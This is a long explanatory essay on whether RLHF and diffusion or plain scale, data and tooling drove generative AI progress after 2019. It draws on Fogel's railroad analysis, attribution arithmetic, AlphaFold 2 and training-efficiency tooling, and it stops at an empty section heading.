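# Did RLHF and diffusion make modern generative AI possible, or did scale? The disagreement over what drove progress since 2019

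## Background: the systems, the two methods and the two positions

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or other media after training on large collections of existing examples. Its best-known products date from 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Stability AI each released a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. Researchers disagree about what made these products possible. Some credit scale, meaning far larger models of the same kinds, trained on far more data with better software. Others credit two newer methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for chatbots and diffusion for images and video. The answer affects forecasts of whether the field can keep advancing by spending more on known methods or will have to wait for discoveries.

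### How a language model comes about

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates how probable each possible next token is. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A model that produces its output one piece at a time like this is called autoregressive.

Pretraining is the stage in which the model learns those probabilities. The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software runs a passage through the network, compares the prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. The right token is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and the training set can be about as large as the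 web. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had some skill at translating, summarizing and answering questions, although nobody had trained it directly for these tasks. The announcement's explanation is that web pages contain examples of all three, so a model that predicts the pages well picks up some skill at each.

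Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017). Earlier recurrent networks processed text one token at a time, so the calculation for the hundredth token had to wait for the ninety-ninth. During training, a transformer processes all positions at once. In an operation called attention, it computes a weight for every other token that a given token has access to, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. A transformer is a stack of layers that perform attention, with some simpler processing in between. This work suits GPUs, chips that do many small calculations in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in 3.5 days on eight GPUs, and it beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German. The transformer is hard to classify in the dispute because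 it was a new idea, but much of its value lay in making training at larger scale practical.

Scale here means parameters, training data and compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. Vaswani and colleagues estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for their larger transformer three years earlier, so GPT-3 took over ten thousand times as much compute. No single GPU could hold GPT-3 during training, so Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, divided it across many, splitting both the layers and the calculations inside each layer. This kind of engineering is called tooling, and people who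 credit scale usually count it on their side.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Lambert gives an example with the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, which researchers made by training the same base model further, answers in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

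Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example prompts paired with good answers. RLHF typically follows. Since about 2024, many developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the model practices on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. In Lambert's rough account, pretraining builds knowledge, fluency and broad abilities, fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, RLHF reshapes whole responses, and RLVR improves performance on questions with checkable answers.

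### What RLHF and diffusion do

In RLHF, people compare a language model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the language model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method suits qualities that people can recognize but can't write as a formula, such as helpfulness.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training software adds random noise to real images, and the model learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. The user can steer the result with a caption.

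The two methods do different jobs, though the debate tends to mention them together. RLHF adjusts a model that can already write, so researchers can compare the model before and after. Diffusion is how an image model learns to make images, so removing it leaves no generator to test. Researchers instead have to compare a diffusion model with another kind of generator, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Evidence that one method was dispensable would therefore not settle whether the other was.

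### Dates

- March 2015: Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, introduced diffusion models, borrowing the idea from statistical physics. They tried it on toy data and small pictures, among them handwritten digits and patches of tree bark.
- June 2017: The transformer paper appeared. In the same month Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.
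- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text.
- May 2020: Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3, which could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.
- June 2020: Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave diffusion its modern form. As far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that diffusion could make high-quality images, and they showed it.
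- March 2022: Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions.
- April 2022: Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from captions by diffusion. The system drew on roughly 650 million captioned images, by the count in *Image Generation Models* (2026).
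- August 2022: Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on the 22nd. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, stressed that people could download the whole model and run it at home. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits earlier work on latent diffusion by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, who cut the computing cost by running the diffusion on a compressed version of the image.
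- November 2022: OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on the 30th. DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, another chatbot trained with human feedback, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time.
- September 2024: OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of the reasoning models. As OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes it, reinforcement learning trains the model to work through a long chain of intermediate text before it answers.
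- 2026: Post-training has moved on to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, in Lambert's outline of the period. RLHF has become one tool among several, and much of the "human" feedback now comes from other AI models.

Both methods were published before 2019 and became central afterwards. Whether they count as new since 2019 depends on whether one dates them by publication or by widespread use.

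*Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) traces diffusion from the 2015 paper, through a closely related method that Yang Song and Stefano Ermon published in 2019, to the work of Ho and colleagues. The idea dates from 2015, but someone dating working image generators would pick 2020. There is a fair case for the later date, because part of that year's improvement came from a different training objective, which extra compute would not have given the original version.

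RLHF is even harder to date. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014, and they cited experiments with human feedback from as early as 2009. They described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, so they presented one of RLHF's founding papers partly as a scaling result. Lambert dates the first use on language models to 2019. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, lists RLHF as a landmark discovery under 2022, the year of ChatGPT. That looks more like the date of a product than of a discovery, but it is probably the one most people remember.

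### The two positions

People who credit scale argue that the transformer, pretraining on unlabeled text, and ways of splitting a model across many GPUs all existed by 2018, and that the main change afterwards was the amount of money and hardware behind them. GPT-3 has almost the same architecture as GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues call their approach a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the earlier model, its data and its training. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 got 63% right and GPT-3 got 76%, or 86% with some worked examples in the prompt. (Some of the test had leaked into GPT-3's training data, but Brown and colleagues judged the effect negligible.) *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion in which experts found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger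 model and more data. Astral Codex Ten holds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. On this view, RLHF made a capable model pleasant to use and diffusion was a good way of using compute to make pictures, but other methods would soon have done the same jobs if neither had existed.

People who credit the methods point to what scale alone did not achieve. A base model is trained to predict the next token of a web page, which is a different goal from doing what a user asks. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) opens by denying that larger models are inherently better at following a user's intent. Its labelers preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT also came from new training on an existing model. According to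 OpenAI (2022), it began from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early that year, and the company applied InstructGPT's methods with small changes in how it collected the data. The change looks sharper in image generation, where diffusion went from no high-quality samples to DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in a little over two years. In this view, scale mattered but was of limited use until someone developed methods that could exploit it.

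The people who built these systems don't divide clearly between the two positions. Ramesh and colleagues begin their DALL-E 2 paper by attributing recent progress in computer vision to scaling on captioned images from the internet, and a few sentences later they name diffusion as a promising new framework for generating images. The essay that lists RLHF among the landmarks also describes most of the years before ChatGPT as spent on scaling. These views are compatible because a method can be necessary and still account for little of the time or money spent. Much of the disagreement comes from treating whether a method was necessary and how much of the effort it took as one question.

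Accounts of this progress usually start in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. OpenAI presented it as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data, and expected further gains from more data and compute. GPT-3 confirmed that expectation a year later. GPT-2 began a series of models that differ mainly in size, so it makes sense to ask how much size alone can explain.

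The choice of starting year also affects the argument. If the period began in 2016, the transformer would count as a new idea, and because almost everything since depends on it, the case for scale would be considerably weaker. Starting in 2019 treats the transformer as already available and narrows the argument to methods that had been described in papers by then but had not yet produced a chatbot or a convincing picture.

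## What "prerequisite", "marginal gain" and "scaling" mean

Someone who calls RLHF a prerequisite for ChatGPT could mean any of four things:

- Strict necessity: nothing else could have done the job.
- Counterfactual delay: something else could have done it, but the result would have come much later.
- Product necessity: the underlying ability was there anyway, but nobody could have made a usable product of it without the method.
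- Share of improvement: the method accounts for a large part of the measured gain.

These claims need different evidence. A single working substitute disproves strict necessity. Proving strict necessity would require ruling out methods that nobody has tried, so few techniques in any field can be securely called strictly necessary. Estimating delay requires knowing who else was working on the problem and how close they were. To test product necessity, researchers can compare the same model with and without the method. To estimate a share, they measure marginal gains. A marginal gain is what one factor adds while the others stay fixed.

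A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. On a small model, the minor adjustments that keep a long training run stable may save hardly any compute, so their measured share of the gain is close to zero. But *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's site, notes that large runs are prone to breaking. Gradients, the signals that tell training software how to adjust each parameter, explode or vanish, or memory runs out. Without some remedy, the large model can't be trained. The opposite also happens. A method can be used for nearly all the work in its field even though people could have replaced it at modest cost, and economic historians have argued about a famous example of this for sixty years.

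### Fogel's railroads

Around 1960 most historians thought that railroads had made American growth possible. Boats carried six times as much freight as railroads in 1851–52, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, pointed out that this shift doesn't prove that growth depended on railroads. If canals and railroads offer nearly the same service, a slightly lower price is enough to move most of the traffic. Whether the railroad mattered to the economy depends on how much cheaper it was than shipping by boat.

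He measured this with what he called the social saving, which is what it would have cost to move all the goods railroads carried in one year between the same places without railroads, minus the actual cost. This deliberately overestimates the saving, because without railroads people would have shipped different goods along different routes. In his 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Fogel put the saving on all freight in 1890 at no more than 4.7 percent of national product, according to *Social savings*, Leunig's (2010) survey of this research. Fogel also used detailed maps of the terrain to lay out 37 canals, about 5,000 miles in total, that would have been worth digging if there had been no railroads.

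The saving from railroads depends heavily on the alternative. By Fogel's data, railroads would have saved the United States over a third of national income if wagons had been the only other way to move goods. Later estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had much the same locomotives but few canals, run from about 20 to 40 percent of national income.

A delay is often easier to think about than a percentage. Lance Davis later expressed the book's conclusion as a delay, saying that without railroads Americans would not have reached the average income of January 1, 1890 until March 31 of that year. Three months of growth could not have made up a loss of 4.7 percent, so he probably had Fogel's lower estimates for farm goods in mind.

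The standard criticism is that the social saving counts only what shippers saved directly. Cheap transport also let factories grow, and Paul David argued in 1969 that if larger factories had lower costs, the true benefit could be ten times Fogel's figure, though he gave no examples of such industries. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, supplied evidence for a related effect. Using county records from the Census of Manufactures, they found that most counties used less labor, capital and material than would have been efficient, so when railroads led factories to expand, revenue rose by more than costs. Their estimate of the loss from removing the railroads depends mostly on what else is allowed to change. With the population held fixed, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower, on top of the 2.7 percent they take from Fogel for higher transport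 costs. If fewer immigrants would have come, the loss is 27 percent.

Money plays a similar part in AI. A popular product attracts investment, which buys compute for the next model, so a method that only made a chatbot pleasant to use might have sped up later progress. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, debated this with a critic in the discussion of his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). The critic valued ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought it more reasonable to ask how much investment had come earlier, and by how long. He guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16, so their views were fairly close once both were estimating delay. These guesses concern ChatGPT as a whole,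 of which RLHF was one ingredient.

### Prerequisite for what?

A claim of necessity also needs a target. Three of them come up in this debate, and people often slide from one to another.

The first target is what language models can do, meaning the hardest translation, proof or program they can produce when prompted well. The second is how usable they are as assistants, meaning how reliably an ordinary person gets that performance by asking in plain words. The third is how realistic generated images and video are and how closely they follow their captions.

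A text model can have abilities that are hard to use. For example, a base model may contain the answer to a question but output five more questions, because pages with one question often continue with others. Getting a model to show abilities it already has is called elicitation. If RLHF is mostly elicitation, it could be essential to assistants while adding almost nothing to what models can do. This distinction doesn't apply to diffusion, because an image generator gets its abilities from diffusion training.

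The target also determines how large a gain looks. Researchers often express a technique's value as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement. InstructGPT's labelers preferred the tuned model to an untuned GPT-3 a hundred times its size, so by their preferences the gain from tuning is enormous. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the same tuning might bring no gain. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, puts RLHF in a category of changes that are important but not really quantifiable as efficiency. That seems right if efficiency means reaching a given level of text prediction with less compute, but one can at least try to quantify the gain in usability.

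Forecasts have the same ambiguity. In *We have achieved Noob Gains in AI*, phdead predicted that progress would slow after a run of easy gains, then explained in the discussion that this meant research innovations and agreed that applications still had plenty of easy gains ahead. A reader who had products in mind would have thought the forecast was much bolder than it was.

### Why shares depend on the order of counting

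Even with a fixed target, the question "how much of the progress came from X?" may have no single answer. Suppose a chatbot's value is its ability multiplied by its usability. If ability rises from 1 to 100 over some years and usability rises from 1 to 5, value rises from 1 to 500, a gain of 499 points.

If ability improves first, value rises from 1 to 100, and better usability then raises it to 500. Usability adds 400 points, or 80 percent of the total gain. If usability improves first, it raises value from 1 to 5, which is 4 points, or less than 1 percent of the total gain. Both calculations are correct. They differ because multiplying by five adds more points when the starting value is higher.

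| Order of counting | Points for ability | Points for usability |
|---|---|---|
| Ability first | 99 | 400 |
| Usability first | 495 | 4 |
| Average of the two | 297 | 202 |

So an advocate of scale can truthfully say that 495 of the 499 points would vanish without the rise in ability, and an advocate of RLHF can truthfully say that 400 would vanish without the rise in usability. Together they have claimed 895 points. Christiano made a similar complaint about his critic's accounting: anyone who credits ChatGPT this generously must do the same for the transformer, the founding of OpenAI, Google's decisions and much else, and the total comes to many times the investment there is to explain. (He later granted that effects of this kind need not add up to 100 percent.)

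One solution is to average each factor's marginal gain over every possible order. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) does this for programs that classify images, where compute, data and algorithms can improve in six different orders. The averages are called Shapley values and come from a method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. The share assigned to algorithms ranges from 25 to 71 percent, depending on which two programs are compared. Averaging is fair to both factors, but it doesn't reflect the order in which the improvements actually happened. Large language models existed before RLHF turned them into products, so OpenAI in 2022 was adding usability last.

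Another solution is to count in multiples. A 500-fold rise is a 100-fold rise times a fivefold one, in either order, and on a logarithmic scale usability accounts for 26 percent of it. Compute-equivalent gains are attractive because they multiply in the same way. But they no longer combine so simply when a technique's benefit changes with scale, and they also depend on the level of performance chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu note that more compute easily gets an old method to a low level of performance, so new algorithms look unimportant there. At a high level, the old method might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. In their analysis, the choice of level could change the estimated pace of algorithmic progress about tenfold.

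### Three thought experiments

Suppose a laboratory in 2019 had the chips of 2026 but could not use RLHF. Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train, with nanochat, a recent model by Andrej Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 in that 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to code tuned to the machines and 8 to better data. With new chips and everything else from 2019, GPT-2 would therefore still cost around $7,000. With enough of those chips, the laboratory could train something like GPT-3 and go well beyond it, provided its engineers worked out how to keep such large runs from failing. The result would be a very able base model. Whether the laboratory could turn it into an assistant would depend on how well supervised fine-tuning and similar methods worked.

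A laboratory with complete instructions for RLHF and diffusion, but only the compute that went into GPT-2 (32 of Google's chips for a week), could build a polite assistant that knows little. The small InstructGPT model gives some idea of the result. It is slightly smaller than GPT-2, though OpenAI pretrained it on far more text than GPT-2. People liked its answers, but nobody would expect it to write a long program. The laboratory could also use diffusion to make convincing pictures of faces or bedrooms, as researchers did in 2020, but it probably could not train a system like DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images.

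In the multiplication example, the laboratory with the chips finishes at 100 and the one with the methods at 5. These correspond to the two orders of counting, which is why people who picture different laboratories reach different verdicts. Researchers have run this experiment on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on modern hardware. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems. This supports the claim that better hardware and better solvers contributed about equally, but it doesn't show whether either was indispensable, because both combinations solved many problems.

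In the last thought experiment, a laboratory in 2026 is forbidden to use diffusion. It has ample compute and huge collections of captioned images, and it can still build GANs or autoregressive image models. If it needs twice the compute to match its rivals, then diffusion is a marginal gain, with a compute-equivalent gain of two. If it can't match them with any amount of compute, the case that diffusion is strictly necessary becomes much stronger. Even if the laboratory succeeded, we wouldn't know how long progress would have been delayed without diffusion. Researchers in 2026 know how to caption and compress images partly because of years of work on diffusion, and a laboratory in 2020 would not have had that knowledge.

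### Where scaling stops and technique begins

Strictly speaking, scaling means using more compute, parameters or data with an otherwise unchanged method. Larger models have almost always come with changes to their training as well, and several of the most valuable changes are borderline cases between scaling and a change of method.

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a better rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and data, known as Chinchilla after the model they trained with it. Developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. With the compute that went into GPT-3, OpenAI could have trained a model with 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens instead of one with 175 billion on 300 billion. The rule is probably best called a technique rather than scaling, because it adds no compute, although calling it an invention feels odd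 when it only changes two numbers. Byrnes suggests that the mistake survived so long because it cost little until training runs became huge, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs. In that sense scaling led to the discovery, and a laboratory with little compute would have had little use for the rule.

MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calls techniques whose benefit grows with compute "scale-dependent innovations". The transformer is another example. In Byrnes's illustration, its efficiency advantage over the older recurrent networks is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. Suppose nobody improves the algorithm after 2018 and developers only build larger models. A statistician comparing each year's models with the old networks would still record a tenfold gain in algorithms. That gain can be credited to both the transformer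 and the added compute, just as the 499 points could be credited to both ability and usability.

Sources classify faster attention code differently. Ordinary attention code writes a large table of weights to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention, from 2022, works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. It computes the same result, and in some setups it makes training three times as fast. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues mention it among algorithmic improvements. Byrnes classifies it as an optimization, since a count of arithmetic operations wouldn't capture the speedup. Under the usual definition, it is tooling and belongs with scale, because it lets the same chips do more of the same work.

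Counting such work only once matters more. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips run at 60 percent of their theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 percent until engineers bring it back to 60. Anyone who has already counted all the new chips at 60 percent would count the repair twice by also recording it as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms.

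The classification of data matters most, because people who credit scale usually count data as part of it, and much of the progress in data was in quality. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* groups algorithms and data together as software, as opposed to compute. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, prefers to separate algorithms, data and compute, because grouping the first two credits researchers' ideas with what better training text achieved. Filtering web text with a classifier is hard to place. Developers train a small model to predict which pages will help a language model learn, then discard the rest. This leaves less data, so it isn't scaling in the plain sense, and building the classifier takes some ingenuity, but the language model and its training method stay the same. Filtering was also an old idea by then, since OpenAI had selected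 GPT-2's training pages by whether Reddit users had upvoted links to them. It is reasonable to count a larger collection as scale and a better-chosen one as data quality, and to credit neither to RLHF or diffusion.

Synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from, is even harder to classify. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT and kept 97 percent of its abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. The gain in efficiency is about thirtyfold only if one leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT would have had nothing to learn from. The method for producing synthetic text is a technique, the text is data, and the quality of both depends on the compute used to train the first model. When the text consists of worked solutions from a model trained by reinforcement learning,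 that training also deserves part of the credit. An estimate of how much "data" contributed to progress, if it includes such text, therefore also counts some of the contribution of the methods that data is being compared with.

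## The argument that progress came from scale, data and tooling

The essay in which phdead, a pseudonymous machine-learning researcher, predicted a slowdown appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2022, soon after OpenAI presented InstructGPT and DALL-E 2. (The "noob gains" of its title are weightlifters' slang for the quick progress of beginners.) It is a fairly complete statement of the case for scale, and it breaks into four claims:

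- The ideas behind huge models all date from 2018 or earlier. phdead names transformers, pipeline parallelism (spreading a model's layers over many chips) and self-supervised learning (training on data that supplies its own answers, as text does).
- The celebrated systems since then, including DALL-E 2 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, are mostly larger versions of their predecessors.
- Better chips and easier software made the enlargement possible.
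- Recent progress was therefore enlargement, while invention stalled.

In the comments, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and early advocate of scaling, restated the argument that a few relatively small innovations such as the transformer unlocked scaling and companies spent far more money on it. In Gwern's account, the innovations and the spending together used up a "compute overhang", computing power that was available before anyone had a good use for it. phdead called this summary "spot on" and added that the overhang also came from thirty years of Moore's law and from Nvidia tuning its chips for neural networks. The two mostly agreed about where GPT-3 came from but disagreed about whether to call it progress. phdead thought progress had slowed and expected the slowdown to continue, while Gwern did not accept that it had slowed.

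### How old the ideas were

The dates support this argument well for text. The transformer is from 2017, and in 2018 OpenAI combined it with self-supervised pretraining and Google engineers published a pipeline method. phdead concedes that self-supervised learning did not overtake older training methods for images until 2020.

The list is selective. Diffusion took its modern form in 2020, and some of the tools for training very large models also came after 2018. Nvidia's Megatron, which splits the arithmetic inside each layer across chips, and Microsoft's ZeRO, which divides the optimizer's stored data among them, both appeared in 2019. If these count as engineering, the claim is only that the later ideas were engineering ideas, which is weaker and probably closer to the truth.

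The essay also leaves out RLHF, although the InstructGPT paper, an obvious counterexample, had appeared about two months earlier. phdead could reply that RLHF, like diffusion, was first published before 2018. But almost any method looks old when dated by its first publication, so that date is weak evidence of whether progress after 2019 depended on developing these methods further.

### Which systems were larger versions

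GPT-3 fits the description. Chinchilla, the essay's example of the best language models of the day, fits less well, because it used about as much training compute as DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters. DALL-E 2 had fewer parameters than the first DALL-E and used a diffusion generator instead of an autoregressive one.

AlphaFold 2 is the clearest counterexample to this argument. It predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. *Before and after AlphaFold2* explains that the first AlphaFold, from 2018, used a convolutional network (the kind then standard for images) to estimate the distances between amino acids, and a separate optimization step to search for a shape that matched them. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) calls AlphaFold 2 "a completely different model".

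The new network keeps two tables. One holds the sequences of related proteins, which help show which amino acids touch each other, because those that touch tend to change together over evolution. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Information passes between the tables in each of 48 blocks, whereas in earlier work it passed only once. The network also updates the pair table by considering three amino acids at a time. It uses the entries for A and B and for B and C to correct the entry for A and C, since the three distances have to be geometrically consistent. A second module then places every amino acid in space directly, and the whole network runs again on its own output to refine the result.

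At CASP14, a blind test on newly solved protein structures, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Training one model took about 11 days on 64 of Google's TPU chips (128 cores). That is about three times the chip time used for GPT-2, and very little compared with GPT-3's.

DeepMind did enlarge the data. The first AlphaFold trained on 29,427 structures, according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*, while its successor used a larger set of experimental structures and about 356,000 predictions from an earlier version of itself. These predictions considerably improved accuracy, but Jumper and colleagues could reach high accuracy without them. Researchers who later rebuilt the system got strong results from as few as 1,000 experimental structures. When Jumper and colleagues removed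 components one at a time, they found that many mechanisms contributed. Attention is at the core of the program, as phdead said, but phdead was wrong about what had changed.

### The Bitter Lesson, and a test of it

The best-known version of the scale view is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back at AI research on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had built human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning overtook those programs as compute became cheaper.

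AlphaFold 2 poses a problem for Sutton's bitter lesson, because its designers built in knowledge of geometry and biology and say this let it learn efficiently from limited data. A defender can answer that the lesson is about the long run. In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried the general approach, using ordinary transformer blocks without AlphaFold 2's triangle operations or its table of related proteins. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 9 million structures, using flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

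On CAMEO22, the easier of two tests, SimpleFold scored 0.837 for overall shape, where 1 is a perfect match, and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.863. On CASP14, the scores were 0.720 and 0.845. Size clearly helped, since a version with 100 million parameters scored only 0.611 on CASP14. The plain model therefore reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, four years later. But nearly all of its training structures were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and another specialized program, ESMFold. Researchers had to design the specialized models before the general one had enough to learn from, so this is weak evidence that scale could have replaced the redesign in 2020.

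Other versions of the view are about language models and are stronger. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has recalled that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as big, because the field lacked ideas, but that after GPT-3 he knew exactly what to do with one. "Better algorithms become a bonus, not a necessity", he said, though he added that this might not last forever. His claim is narrower than phdead's, since he was describing what limited the next step and said little about how the field had reached that point.

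Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, with new abilities coming from doing more or less the same thing at larger scale. Ord also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who described the models of 2020 to 2023 as trained on ever more internet text "with a tiny bit of other training on top". That other training includes RLHF, but the people who credit RLHF never claimed that it used much compute.

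Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written for GPT-3's second anniversary, attributes the field's improvement "almost entirely" to hardware and better use of it. His evidence comes from rereading old papers. Some described elaborate systems with a dozen components that produced a small gain and then disappeared. Others reported years of work on automated architecture search that, in his view, achieved less than enlarging a standard model would have. Still others had the right idea, but the researchers lacked the data and compute to make it work, so weaker ideas beat it. These are a wide reader's impressions rather than measurements, though Ho and colleagues also attribute most of the gain in text prediction to compute. Gwern makes an exception for images. He writes that nobody expected diffusion to take over when it did, and that he had seen no one explain, even afterwards, why they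 should have.

### What the tooling did

phdead's claim about hardware and software is the best supported of the four. The essay's example is AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 by winning an image recognition contest. Its design was about 25 years old. In the meantime chips had become almost a thousand times faster, and phdead guesses that with better memory and connections the effective gain was closer to a million. The software is less familiar, and its three main parts did quite different things.

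PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2017, saved researchers' time. To train a network, a program has to work out how each parameter affects the error. Researchers once derived and coded much of this themselves, separately for each kind of chip. With PyTorch and rivals such as TensorFlow, they write only the calculation from input to output, and the library works out the rest and runs it on the available hardware. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard in January 2020. It reported that switching had cut the time to try out an idea in generative modeling from weeks to days, a saving that measures of training compute don't include.

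Parallel training made the largest models possible. GPT-3's parameters, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes, and the GPUs of the time held 32 each. Training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, including the gradients and optimizer state, or 2.8 terabytes in total. Storing that would take 88 GPUs, not counting intermediate results. Even at its full rated speed, a single GPU would have needed nearly 80 years to train the model.

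Dividing a model's layers among GPUs leaves most of them idle at any moment. If eight GPUs hold successive parts of the model and one batch of text passes through, each GPU works only an eighth of the time. Pipeline parallelism cuts the batch into small pieces, so the first GPU can start on the second piece while the second GPU handles the first. With 32 pieces, the batch takes 32 + 7 = 39 steps, and each GPU is busy for 32 of them, or 82 percent of the time. The batch requires the same arithmetic as before but finishes more than six times faster.

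FlashAttention, by Tri Dao and colleagues, speeds up attention inside a single GPU. It keeps the table of attention weights out of main memory, because moving such tables takes longer than the arithmetic. For every attention operation in every layer, the table would have a million entries for a passage of 1,000 tokens and 64 million for one of 8,000. The GPU has to recalculate some values later instead of fetching them, but in one test memory traffic still fell from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4 and running time from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3. A medium-sized GPT-2 that took 21 days to train with a popular library, or 11.5 with Megatron, took 6.9 with FlashAttention and predicted text equally well. Memory use now grows in proportion to the length of the passage rather than to its square, so much longer inputs became practical.

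The recalculation raised the number of arithmetic operations in that test from 66.6 billion to 75.2 billion. By a count of operations, FlashAttention is about 13 percent less efficient than the code it replaced, although it runs almost six times as fast. Statistics on efficiency usually count operations, so such work hardly appears in them. *Compute Multipliers* (2023) suggests thinking of compute as a number of GPUs and hours instead. Keeping chips busy then appears as a gain, but few developers publish those figures in enough detail to compare. Even those figures stay flat when the work only stops utilization from falling as clusters grow, as in Byrnes's example.

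Tooling therefore contributed more than the efficiency figures show, and most of that contribution supports phdead's side. The work wasn't all routine, though, since FlashAttention is as much an invention as many changes to a model's architecture.

### Whether scaling is itself an invention

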